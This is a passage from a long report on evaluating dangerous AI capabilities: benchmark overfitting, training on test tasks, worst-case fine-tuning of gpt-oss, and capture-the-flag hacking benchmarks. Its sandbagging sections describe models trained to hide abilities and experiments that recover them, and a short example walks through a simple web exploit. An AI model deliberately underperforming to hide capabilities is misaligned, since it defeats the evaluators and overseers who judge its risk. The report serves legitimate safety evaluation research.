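Blum and Hardt show how a test can go wrong in this way with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many random sets of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each item. In their simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 answers determined the leaderboard score. The final submission did far better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed at about 50% on the other 8,000. The inflation grows with the square root of the ratio of submissions to test items, so a shorter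 test is easier to exploit.

Both remedies reveal less about the test data. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a competitor's new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout, the developer first measures a result on the training data. If the result also holds on the hidden test data, the system only confirms it, and otherwise gives a deliberately noisy answer. Either remedy would suit an outside evaluator that keeps its tasks private and has to test many versions of the same model.

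### What happened when researchers rebuilt the tests

Adaptive overfitting has turned out to be much milder in practice than the worst case. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that researchers had been competing on for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources, followed the original labeling procedures as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of old and new models on the rebuilt tests.

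Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The later models lost the least, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning had merely fitted models to the old images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest of their candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their old ImageNet scores.

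Blum and Hardt found something similar in a real contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Two hundred teams made 1,785 valid submissions, which Kaggle scored on 3,600 items for the public leaderboard and on 8,400 held-back items for the final ranking. The gaps between public and final scores were within normal statistical variation. Blum and Hardt suggest that competitors who use a leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

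These results are good evidence that people can reuse a large test for years and still learn which model is better. They are less reassuring about using a test to rule out a dangerous capability, because that depends on a model's absolute score. The best ImageNet model scored 83% on the original images but 72% on new ones that the researchers had tried to match to them. If a safety threshold had been 80%, the model would have crossed it on the old images but not on the new ones. The image tests also had thousands of items, whereas a suite of agent tasks may have only a few dozen.

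Similarly, evaluators have used newer software flaws to check hacking scores. But new items of the same kind still can't show whether a model was trained on that type of task.

### Training on the test task

To measure this effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding test-like material to the first stage of training. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

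To correct for unequal preparation, the researchers trained every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training.

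Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained only some of the older models on the task data, and those models gained a lead over the rest of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. In the second, they gave all the older models the same training, and the lead disappeared.

The other experiment distinguishes task training from leaked test questions. The usual versions of two more tests, ARC and HellaSwag, don't show the model the answer options. The evaluator checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In that format the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points on the same questions. Memorized answers would probably have helped in both formats. Removing the options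 from MMLU eliminated the newer models' lead on that test. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't necessarily know more.

The equal training also made an ability visible in models trained with less computation. On MMLU, the older models had scored no better than chance until they reached roughly 10^22 computing operations in training. After practice on 64,000 examples, they rose above chance at about one-twentieth of that amount. An ability that seems to appear suddenly in a large model may therefore have been detectable earlier, in a much smaller one, if evaluators had prepared the smaller model for the test.

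Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating, and they doubt that anyone could detect or forbid it. They compare it to training at altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up.

### Measurements from 2026

Equal preparation also makes different tests agree more. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, as reported by Zhang (2026), compared 61 models across 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Under ordinary testing, the average was 0.52, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. When every model first trained on each benchmark's own training data, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88%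 of pairs. Much of the disagreement between tests therefore seems to come from uneven preparation and not from real differences in what the models are good at.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained for mathematical reasoning. According to the original developers' figures, tuned variants of one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math, outscored the untuned version by an average of 27 percentage points. Wang and Heckel then gave all the models, including the untuned one, the same two-step preparation. Each model first practised on a single problem with a known answer. It then practised on the test questions without the answers, earning a reward whenever its answer matched the most common one among its own attempts. After this preparation, the 27-point gap almost disappeared.

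Practising on the test questions sounds like contamination, so Wang and Heckel repeated the procedure with only half of them. The models did about equally well on the other half.

Models that had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept a consistent lead even after the equal preparation. Training can evidently add ability beyond familiarity with a task, and an evaluator who dismissed every gain from test-like training would miss that ability.

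The corrected score depends on the practice data. When Wang and Heckel prepared one model with 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, the score varied by less than one point when they changed the single starting problem. A developer that could choose the practice data for a dangerous-capability suite would therefore have considerable influence over the corrected score.

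Wang and Heckel also found that ordinary testing greatly underestimated the untuned models' ability in clinical diagnosis. After preparation, a model was about as accurate as human doctors. A low score in a specialized field can therefore result from an unfamiliar format alone.

None of these experiments used a dangerous-capability suite, and most of the models were small by the standards of 2026. The experiments also don't settle which score an evaluator should use, which depends on the attacker. Someone who can only send requests to a model gets it as the developer trained it. If that training included hundreds of hacking tasks similar to a real attack, the higher score reflects a real increase in danger, even if another model could catch up with the same practice. An attacker who has the weights can train the model on such tasks, so a low score before that training is poor evidence that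 the model is safe from misuse by that attacker.

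## Training toward the test on purpose to find a model's upper limit

An attacker who has a model's weights can train it on a dangerous task, and an evaluator can try the same thing first. The evaluator takes a copy of the model, removes its refusals, trains it hard on tasks like those in the test, and then scores it. If the copy still fails, it is more likely to lack the ability, because an unfamiliar format, a poor prompt or a refusal is less likely to explain the failure.

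Further training of a finished model is called fine-tuning. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say developers must do worst-case fine-tuning before publishing a leading model's weights. They argue that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could get from the weights, while tests on a deliberately altered copy give a tighter upper bound.

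### Why a failure after training is stronger evidence

In the earlier example, a low score cut the chance that a model was dangerous from 20% to 1.8%. Suppose the evaluator now trains every model on the task before scoring it, and 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones score high. Out of 1,000 models, 2 of the 200 dangerous ones and 320 of the 800 harmless ones then score low. A low score therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 1/40, which lowers the chance from 20% to 0.6%.

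Such training makes a low score better evidence of safety if it cuts the share of dangerous models that score low by a larger factor than the share of harmless models that do. Here the first share falls fivefold, from 5% to 1%, and the second less than twofold, from 70% to 40%. If practice had instead enabled 95% of harmless models to score high, a model with a low score would have a 4.8% chance of being dangerous, which is higher than without training. The method therefore needs a test on which most harmless models can't learn to score high just by practising.

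The improvement can change whether a model is released. Under the release rule described earlier, a low score on the original test justified release only if a missed danger was at most 56 times as harmful as a needless delay. That limit is now 160, so the regulator who put the ratio at 100 could approve the model after a low score.

Training toward the test makes a high score a weaker warning of danger. A model with a high score now has a 29% chance of being dangerous instead of 44%, and 322 models get an all-clear instead of 570. The high score is a real warning if attackers can get the weights and repeat the training, but it may be a false alarm if customers can only send requests to the model.

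Training every model before a test can also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves this for benchmark rankings. Under mild conditions, tuning all models before the test produces a single Nash equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing its strategy alone. In that equilibrium, the models are ranked by their underlying quality. Current benchmarks have no such equilibrium. However, the proof concerns rankings, while a safety decision depends on whether one model has crossed a threshold. A developer may also prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability test.

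Training models before a specialized test may also make the test less specific. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* found that when models received equal preparation, a single common factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. That factor closely followed the amount of computation used in training. If the same holds for dangerous-capability tests, a score after training may mostly reflect a model's general capability. This is only a possibility, because the study used ordinary benchmarks and models with at most 14 billion parameters.

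### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

To check whether fine-tuning finds abilities that prompting misses, researchers need models whose true abilities they know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Such a model can serve as a positive control for elicitation methods.

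On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often recovered hidden performance in others too. But when many of the demonstrations were wrong, performance stayed below the model's true level no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used.

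They also tried rewarding correct answers without showing any. This often worked, but it failed when the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward, as happened in mathematics. Evaluators may have to train without demonstrations for the most dangerous abilities, because no human expert can demonstrate a skill that exceeds their own. Wang and Heckel's method needs no training set, and it made model rankings on two mathematics tests agree about as well as training on prepared answers did. But it rewards a model's most common answer, so it probably helps little on tasks where the model is usually wrong.

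Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the problem harder by setting two teams against each other. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and the other had to identify those two. Without training the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability often raised the scores of the models that hid nothing just as much.

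Once the team could fine-tune the models, it identified the hiding model it had missed before. It still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to train on tasks that required tools. Later analysis showed that training on one demonstration would have raised the other hiding model's score on a set of hacking puzzles by 35 percentage points, compared with the 13 points the password unlocked.

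Fine-tuning on the test task brought out the full hidden performance of both models, but it also raised some harmless models' scores by about 10 points. It was therefore a better measure of what a model could do than of whether the model had been hiding that ability. An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability needs to know only what the model can do.

The results depended heavily on the training data. One model hid only its hacking ability, and training it on other subjects recovered almost none of that ability. Training the models to stop refusing did not help with either model. Taylor and colleagues note that this had worked in earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues in 2025, but those studies often used training data much closer to the tests. Evaluators who remove a model's refusals therefore can't assume they have brought out its full ability. A model that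 underperforms deliberately may also be harder to unlock than one that researchers locked with a password.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

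The researchers removed the model's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's framework, because the model was far from the High threshold there and a little more training was unlikely to change that. They compared its results with those of OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below High, and of three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

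In biology, the trained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in writing, and scored lower than o3 on the other three internal tests. On SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added practice aimed at that weakness. A failure that persists after such practice is the strongest kind of evidence for ruling out a dangerous capability.

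Training did little to improve the model's hacking. The gain on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges was within the margin of error, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the trained model scored 3 points below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of five cyber ranges without help. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools.

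Allowing more attempts could still raise the score. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level set. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many while searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them, and their findings contributed to the decision to release. Their comparison probably overstated the increase, because they had not trained the other open models in the same way and so probably underestimated them. But a small increase over existing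 models doesn't show that the total risk is low. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High without any one of them clearly increasing capabilities.

### What the reviewers disputed

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, to examine the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. One rejected recommendation was to stop using the protocol test ProtocolQA to decide whether a model had reached the threshold, because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping the test would leave a major gap.

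The main unresolved dispute was over what counts as High. METR (2025) asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgment, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, the request for clear criteria, only partly addressed.

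The missing criteria weaken the rule-out more than any flaw in the training, because better elicitation makes a model's score more accurate but can't show which score is dangerous. Scoring below o3 is reassuring only if o3 was itself safely below High. o3 had reached expert level on all of its four original biology tests except ProtocolQA. It also fell short of the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench, a newer test of finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. The case that o3 was below High therefore depended heavily on these two tests, and the expert baseline for ProtocolQA is unclear. OpenAI's model card describes 54% as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

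METR's review was also narrow. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

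### How far the result extends

The 99% in the worked example is an assumed success rate for the training, and nobody has measured that rate for real dangerous capabilities. The password experiments mostly used ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics. If a model still fails the test after training, the result therefore shows only that this amount of training, with these data and tools, was not enough.

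Even a small effort can raise a model's score substantially. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end AI chip improving a hacking agent built on an open model. Its score on a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles rose by more than 40% relative to its starting score, without help from a stronger model. By contrast, gpt-oss barely improved at hacking, probably because OpenAI had already trained it extensively to act as an agent. Evaluators therefore can't add the gain measured on one model to another model's score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found better elicitation changed results on some agent tasks much more than switching to a different model version did.

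OpenAI's test may have fallen short of what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple tools and a fairly small training dataset, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. METR also points out that the assumptions about the attacker exclude some plausible cases, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate research and then publishes the result for others to build on.

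More training can't correct a poor choice of tasks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test misses the real threat, which would make its score uninformative, and that low scores are equally common whether or not it does. A low score after training then leaves a 2.6% chance of danger, compared with 0.6% if the test were certain to measure the real threat. Without the training, the chance would be 3.6%. No amount of training can bring it below 2%, so at 2.6%, finding better tasks would help more than further training.

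New tools can also make an existing model more capable. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever training methods, tools or agent abilities change materially. If a model is available only through its developer, the developer can respond to a worrying result by strengthening safeguards or withdrawing the model. A developer can't recall published weights, so Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability. They say that if a later test shows a published model has reached that level, protection has to come from the wider ecosystem.

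## Capture-the-flag hacking challenges

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as good at hacking as possible, it measured the result partly with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. Leading models still failed most of those challenges in August 2025. By April 2026, an Anthropic model had solved all 35 challenges it was tested on from a well-known public set, on every attempt.

### How a challenge works

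The organizers of a competition set up software with a deliberate flaw and hide a string of text, the flag, where only a player who exploits the flaw can read it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HKCert, a Hong Kong competition. The target is a small website that asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The player gets a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag, but the real flag is on a server that the player can reach only over the network.

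One of the files exposes the username and password, both "admin". Another file checks the one-time code with a loose comparison, in which the programming language PHP treats the value "true" as equal to almost any text. A player who logs in with the leaked password and sends "true" in place of the code gets the flag.

An AI agent works through a capture-the-flag challenge by running a command on a Linux machine, reading the output and choosing the next command, until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. A short program checks whether the agent found the right string. This makes the test inexpensive to run many times, and nobody has to judge how good an attack was.

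All-or-nothing scoring is a drawback, so Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions. On the HKCert task, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly and got the flag, but failed to name the file that contained the faulty check.

### Why developers treated the puzzles as a minimum requirement

In the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had each required skill at finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose a test for each skill, using capture-the-flag challenges for the first. It regards excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability in cybersecurity.

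On this reasoning, a low score on the puzzles is enough to rule out dangerous hacking ability, because a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself should be able to find a flaw that someone planted for players to find.

The reasoning is weaker for a model that only assists a person. In 2025, Claude failed every challenge at two elite competitions, but that same year Anthropic banned a user with limited coding ability who had been developing malware with Claude's help. A model can evidently help a criminal long before it can solve the hardest challenges.

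### Cybench and the developers' own sets

Cybench is a public set of 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and March 2024. Zhang and colleagues took 17 from Hack The Box, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert. The challenges cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

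Older challenge sets mostly relied on organizers' guesses about difficulty. Cybench measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took in competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The Hack The Box event alone had 4,493 teams, so an ordinary professional would probably need much longer.

OpenAI has its own set of challenges, which outsiders can't run. It picks public challenges, and an in-house expert sorts them into high-school, college and professional levels. At the upper two levels, a solution has to chain at least two steps and can't be copied from a textbook. In July 2025, OpenAI rebuilt the set with newer challenges and removed trivial ones, so GPT-4o's 2024 score of 1% at the professional level isn't directly comparable with later scores.

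Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 on both public challenges and some of the company's own. The UK AI Security Institute has a suite of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The institute built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder.

### How the scores rose

Zhang and colleagues first ran Cybench on eight models in 2024, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved any task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Three attempts and a better terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only to 20%.

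Anthropic later tested its own models on a version of Cybench. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scored 0.89, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) scored 0.96, and both Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) scored 1.00. Because of infrastructure limits, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on only 35 of the 40 tasks. It gave the model ten attempts at each, so a score of 1.00 means that all 350 attempts succeeded.

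These figures are corrected because Anthropic had found that its grading program sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, which made some earlier published scores too low. Such errors matter most near the top of the scale, where they can hide that a test is saturated.

Scores on OpenAI's set rose even faster. XBOW (2025), a company that sells AI hacking tools, pointed out that the newly released GPT-5 did slightly worse than the older o3 in OpenAI's August 2025 comparison. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), scores then rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

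Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages measure different things. Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview is the share of single attempts that succeeded. OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. By the usual formula, a challenge that the model solves in only one of the 16 runs counts as 75% solved, and one it solves in two counts as 95%. If all the challenges were equally hard, a pass@12 of 27% would mean that about 2.6% of single attempts succeed, and 76% would mean about 11%, so a model scoring 76% could still fail most attempts.

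OpenAI credited much of the November jump to compaction, a technique that lets a model keep working after it reaches the limit on how much text it can process at once. Most hacking puzzles involve trying many paths, and the commands produce long logs that count toward this limit. An attacker could also use compaction, so the increase was relevant to the threat.

Irregular, which tested the model for OpenAI, found no such improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of Irregular's 18 easy challenges, 9 of the 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. Irregular had access to tools for compaction but little time to experiment with them. The contrast suggests that the higher score came largely from longer runs and that the model was little better at the individual steps.

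Later scores are harder to compare. In *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI listed a capture-the-flag score of 77.6%, against 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, in a table of selling points that also included coding and office work. OpenAI wrote in the system card from the same day that the two models matched on the professional set. The launch post doesn't give the number of attempts. If its figures are for single attempts, both statements could be true, because a model's score can rise when it solves the same puzzles more often, even if it solves no new ones.

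The published capture-the-flag figure for GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is 88%, but it comes from a weak source, The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated high cybersecurity threat after capture the flag tests* (2026). OpenAI reported that the pass rate on its cyber ranges fell from 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 73% for GPT-5.4.

Open-weight models scored far lower. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026), Meta's Code World Model solved 25% of Cybench with ten attempts per task, and comparable open models solved 17% to 27%. The report attributes the low scores to the limits of "frontier LLMs", although a month earlier Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench task it was given. Elicitation failures also explained part of the shortfall. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes described a strategy without carrying it out, which the researchers saw as a possible soft refusal.

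### What developers and testers concluded from the top scores

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic wrote that Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". The model had saturated nearly all of the company's capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic was considering whether to keep reporting them and had already shifted its attention to finding and exploiting flaws in real software.

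Anthropic's own results show that perfect scores can conceal large differences in capability. Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview are indistinguishable on Cybench. But Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably in a later test based on the same flaws. An evaluator with only the Cybench scores would have had no reason to treat Mythos Preview differently.

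Some testers had given up on the public sets earlier. In July 2026, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company had judged public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. He said its agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human experts. Slater has a commercial interest in presenting old tests as obsolete, but his account fits the scores. It also suggests that deliberately reaching the top of a public test can take little effort.

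Harder private sets stayed useful for longer. In the spring of 2026, the UK institute's expert tasks were still useful for comparing GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on them. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview did marginally better on the institute's simulated corporate attack, completing it in 3 of 10 runs against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. A difference of one run is too small to show which model is the better attacker.

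OpenAI also kept its capture-the-flag challenges, which are still listed on the contents page of its May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant. By July, however, the company was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Once a developer applies High safeguards to its whole range, a test for ruling out High has little effect on which safeguards a model gets.

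### Published solutions

After a competition, organizers and players usually publish detailed solutions called write-ups. These are useful for learning hacking, and they also end up in training data. Zhang and colleagues thank the organizers of all four Cybench competitions for publishing challenges along with write-ups. Training data that includes web text from after mid-2024 may therefore contain solutions to every task.

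Of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the concern that it had seen the challenges in training. Its training data ran to April 2024, a month after the newest competition, and it scored highest. Zhang and colleagues could not tell how much any exposure had helped. Nearly all the tasks that the other models solved had come out after their training data ended.

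They also cite a more striking case from another set of challenges, based on an annual competition that New York University students run. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but got no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 puzzles may have been harder, and the result comes from a single model, but memorized solutions are an obvious explanation.

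OpenAI's set has the same weakness. The company doesn't disclose which puzzles it selected, but the puzzles and many of their solutions are public. Anthropic also hasn't reported how much of its models' perfect scores might come from memory. That question matters less for judging the threat from Mythos Preview, because the model also found flaws in real software that nobody had written up.

### Live competitions

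A model can't have trained on write-ups of a new competition, because none exist until it ends. Anthropic says it also enters Claude in such events because human teams provide a baseline and a contest of a few days leaves no time to retrain the model. The lack of time also prevents adaptive overfitting, since a developer can't adjust a model to results the developer hasn't seen. But a live event, like any new set of puzzles, can't correct for training on older puzzles of the same kind.

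Anthropic entered Claude in seven events in 2025. Two were defensive contests, in which students protect a network from human attackers. Claude came 10th of 28 in one, where the attackers went easier on it than on the human teams, and 6th of 9 in the other. The rest were puzzle competitions:

| Competition | Date | Challenges solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, for high-school students | March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
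| Hack The Box, AI against humans | March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF | April | none | not given |
| DEF CON qualifier | April | none | not given |
| Airbnb, for technology companies | June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier are among the hardest events in the world, and about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. Claude struggled with difficult puzzles but was very fast on the ones it could do. At the Airbnb event, it solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, then solved only two more in two days.

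How people ran Claude also affected its results. At Hack The Box, the researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. At PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly when a person copied puzzles into a chat window, and did much better once it could use a Linux machine with hacking tools.

A few months later, another company's model, GPT-5, came 25th of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the eight top-rated events of 2025. Palisade Research entered the model, and its researchers Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report the results in *GPT-5 at CTFs*. Palisade also entered GPT-5 in CorCTF, where it came 49th of 474, and snakeCTF, where it came 43rd of 518. GPT-5 took 35 minutes to solve one ASIS puzzle, which required breaking a home-made signature scheme. Only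 32 teams solved that puzzle, and their median time was almost six hours.

The ranking makes GPT-5 look somewhat stronger than it was. It solved only ten challenges across the three events, so a team evidently didn't need to solve many to beat most of the field. The world's third-ranked team finished just one place ahead of GPT-5 at ASIS, which suggests that a single event is a noisy measure. The researchers copied puzzles into ChatGPT by hand for part of the work and showed it the error messages when a solution failed. Judging by Anthropic's experience at PicoCTF, this may have hurt the model's performance more than it helped.

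GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's set, and OpenAI judged it to be below High. Yet the same model could beat nine out of ten teams on new puzzles. Without human scores on OpenAI's challenges, readers could not know that a model scoring 27% could do so well against human teams.

### What the format leaves out

A player in a capture-the-flag competition gets the target's address and knows that it has a flaw, while a real attacker has to choose the target and work out what to look for. In one of OpenAI's cyber ranges, the model had to realize that a server was running a modified program, find a copy elsewhere on the network, work out how it functioned and then attack the server. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the instructions would have been to analyze the program. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to complete this range. Earlier models had completed it only when they were given the memory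 addresses they needed.

Capture-the-flag puzzles are also short. OpenAI requires its puzzles to have at least two linked steps, whereas an intrusion into a company may take dozens, and an early mistake can ruin later steps. GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests but solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and recovery over many stages. A month later, GPT-5.4 solved 5 of the benchmark's 11 challenges.

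In these challenges, nobody defends the target while the model works. The model can make hundreds of clumsy attempts without setting off an alarm, and under pass@12 scoring it gets credit if any one of 12 runs succeeds. On a monitored network, the first few failures might get an attacker locked out.

Real machines are also messier than puzzles. In one of the defensive contests, Claude could never log on to one server because an animated aquarium appeared at every login and filled Claude's memory with pictures of fish.

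Capture-the-flag challenges don't test whether a model can find flaws that nobody planted, which is their biggest omission for the threat described in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Organizers make sure that each puzzle has a solution players can reach. Most real code has no flaw worth exploiting, so a searcher has to tell false leads from real ones and decide when to stop. Someone who finds a real flaw may still be unable to turn it into a working attack. Opus 4.6 usually failed at this step with Firefox. Tests such as ExploitBench directly measure the ability to turn a flaw into an attack.

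### Whether the rise came early enough

A warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, so the table lists the scores alongside reports of models working on previously unknown flaws.

| Date | Capture-the-flag results | Unknown flaws in real software |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Claude solves nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier | A researcher finds a flaw in Linux with o3 |
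| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on OpenAI's set | AI systems find 18 flaws in a US government contest |
| November–December 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76%, and Opus 4.5 scores 0.89 on Cybench | OpenAI reports that its Aardvark agent has found new flaws in open-source software |
| February–March 2026 | Opus 4.6 scores 1.00 on Cybench | Opus 4.6 finds flaws in Firefox but rarely exploits them |
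| April 2026 | Mythos Preview scores 1.00 on Cybench | Mythos Preview finds and exploits flaws in major operating systems and browsers |

High scores on the puzzles came too late to warn evaluators that models could find unknown flaws. In the Linux case that Reworr and colleagues cite, o3 found the flaw in code that the researcher Sean Heelan had chosen for it to read. On OpenAI's puzzles, o3 was only slightly better than GPT-5. An evaluator who waited for a high score would have noticed this ability about half a year after Heelan reported it. A low puzzle score therefore could not rule out that a model could find new flaws with an expert's guidance. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong to rate these models below High, since that level requires a model to automate both the discovery and the exploitation of important flaws.

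The scores gave better warning of models that exploit unknown flaws with little human help. OpenAI published the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card on November 18, 2025. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff 98 days after that date and announced the model 140 days after it. OpenAI used part of that time to prepare. In December it said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level, and in February it applied High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could no longer rule that level out.

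Three to five months is short notice for securing a hospital or a power company. The notice was short partly because models went from failing most of the challenges to solving most of them in a single quarter. A suite with more difficult tasks might have shown a steadier rise, though it would not have tested the skills missing from these challenges.

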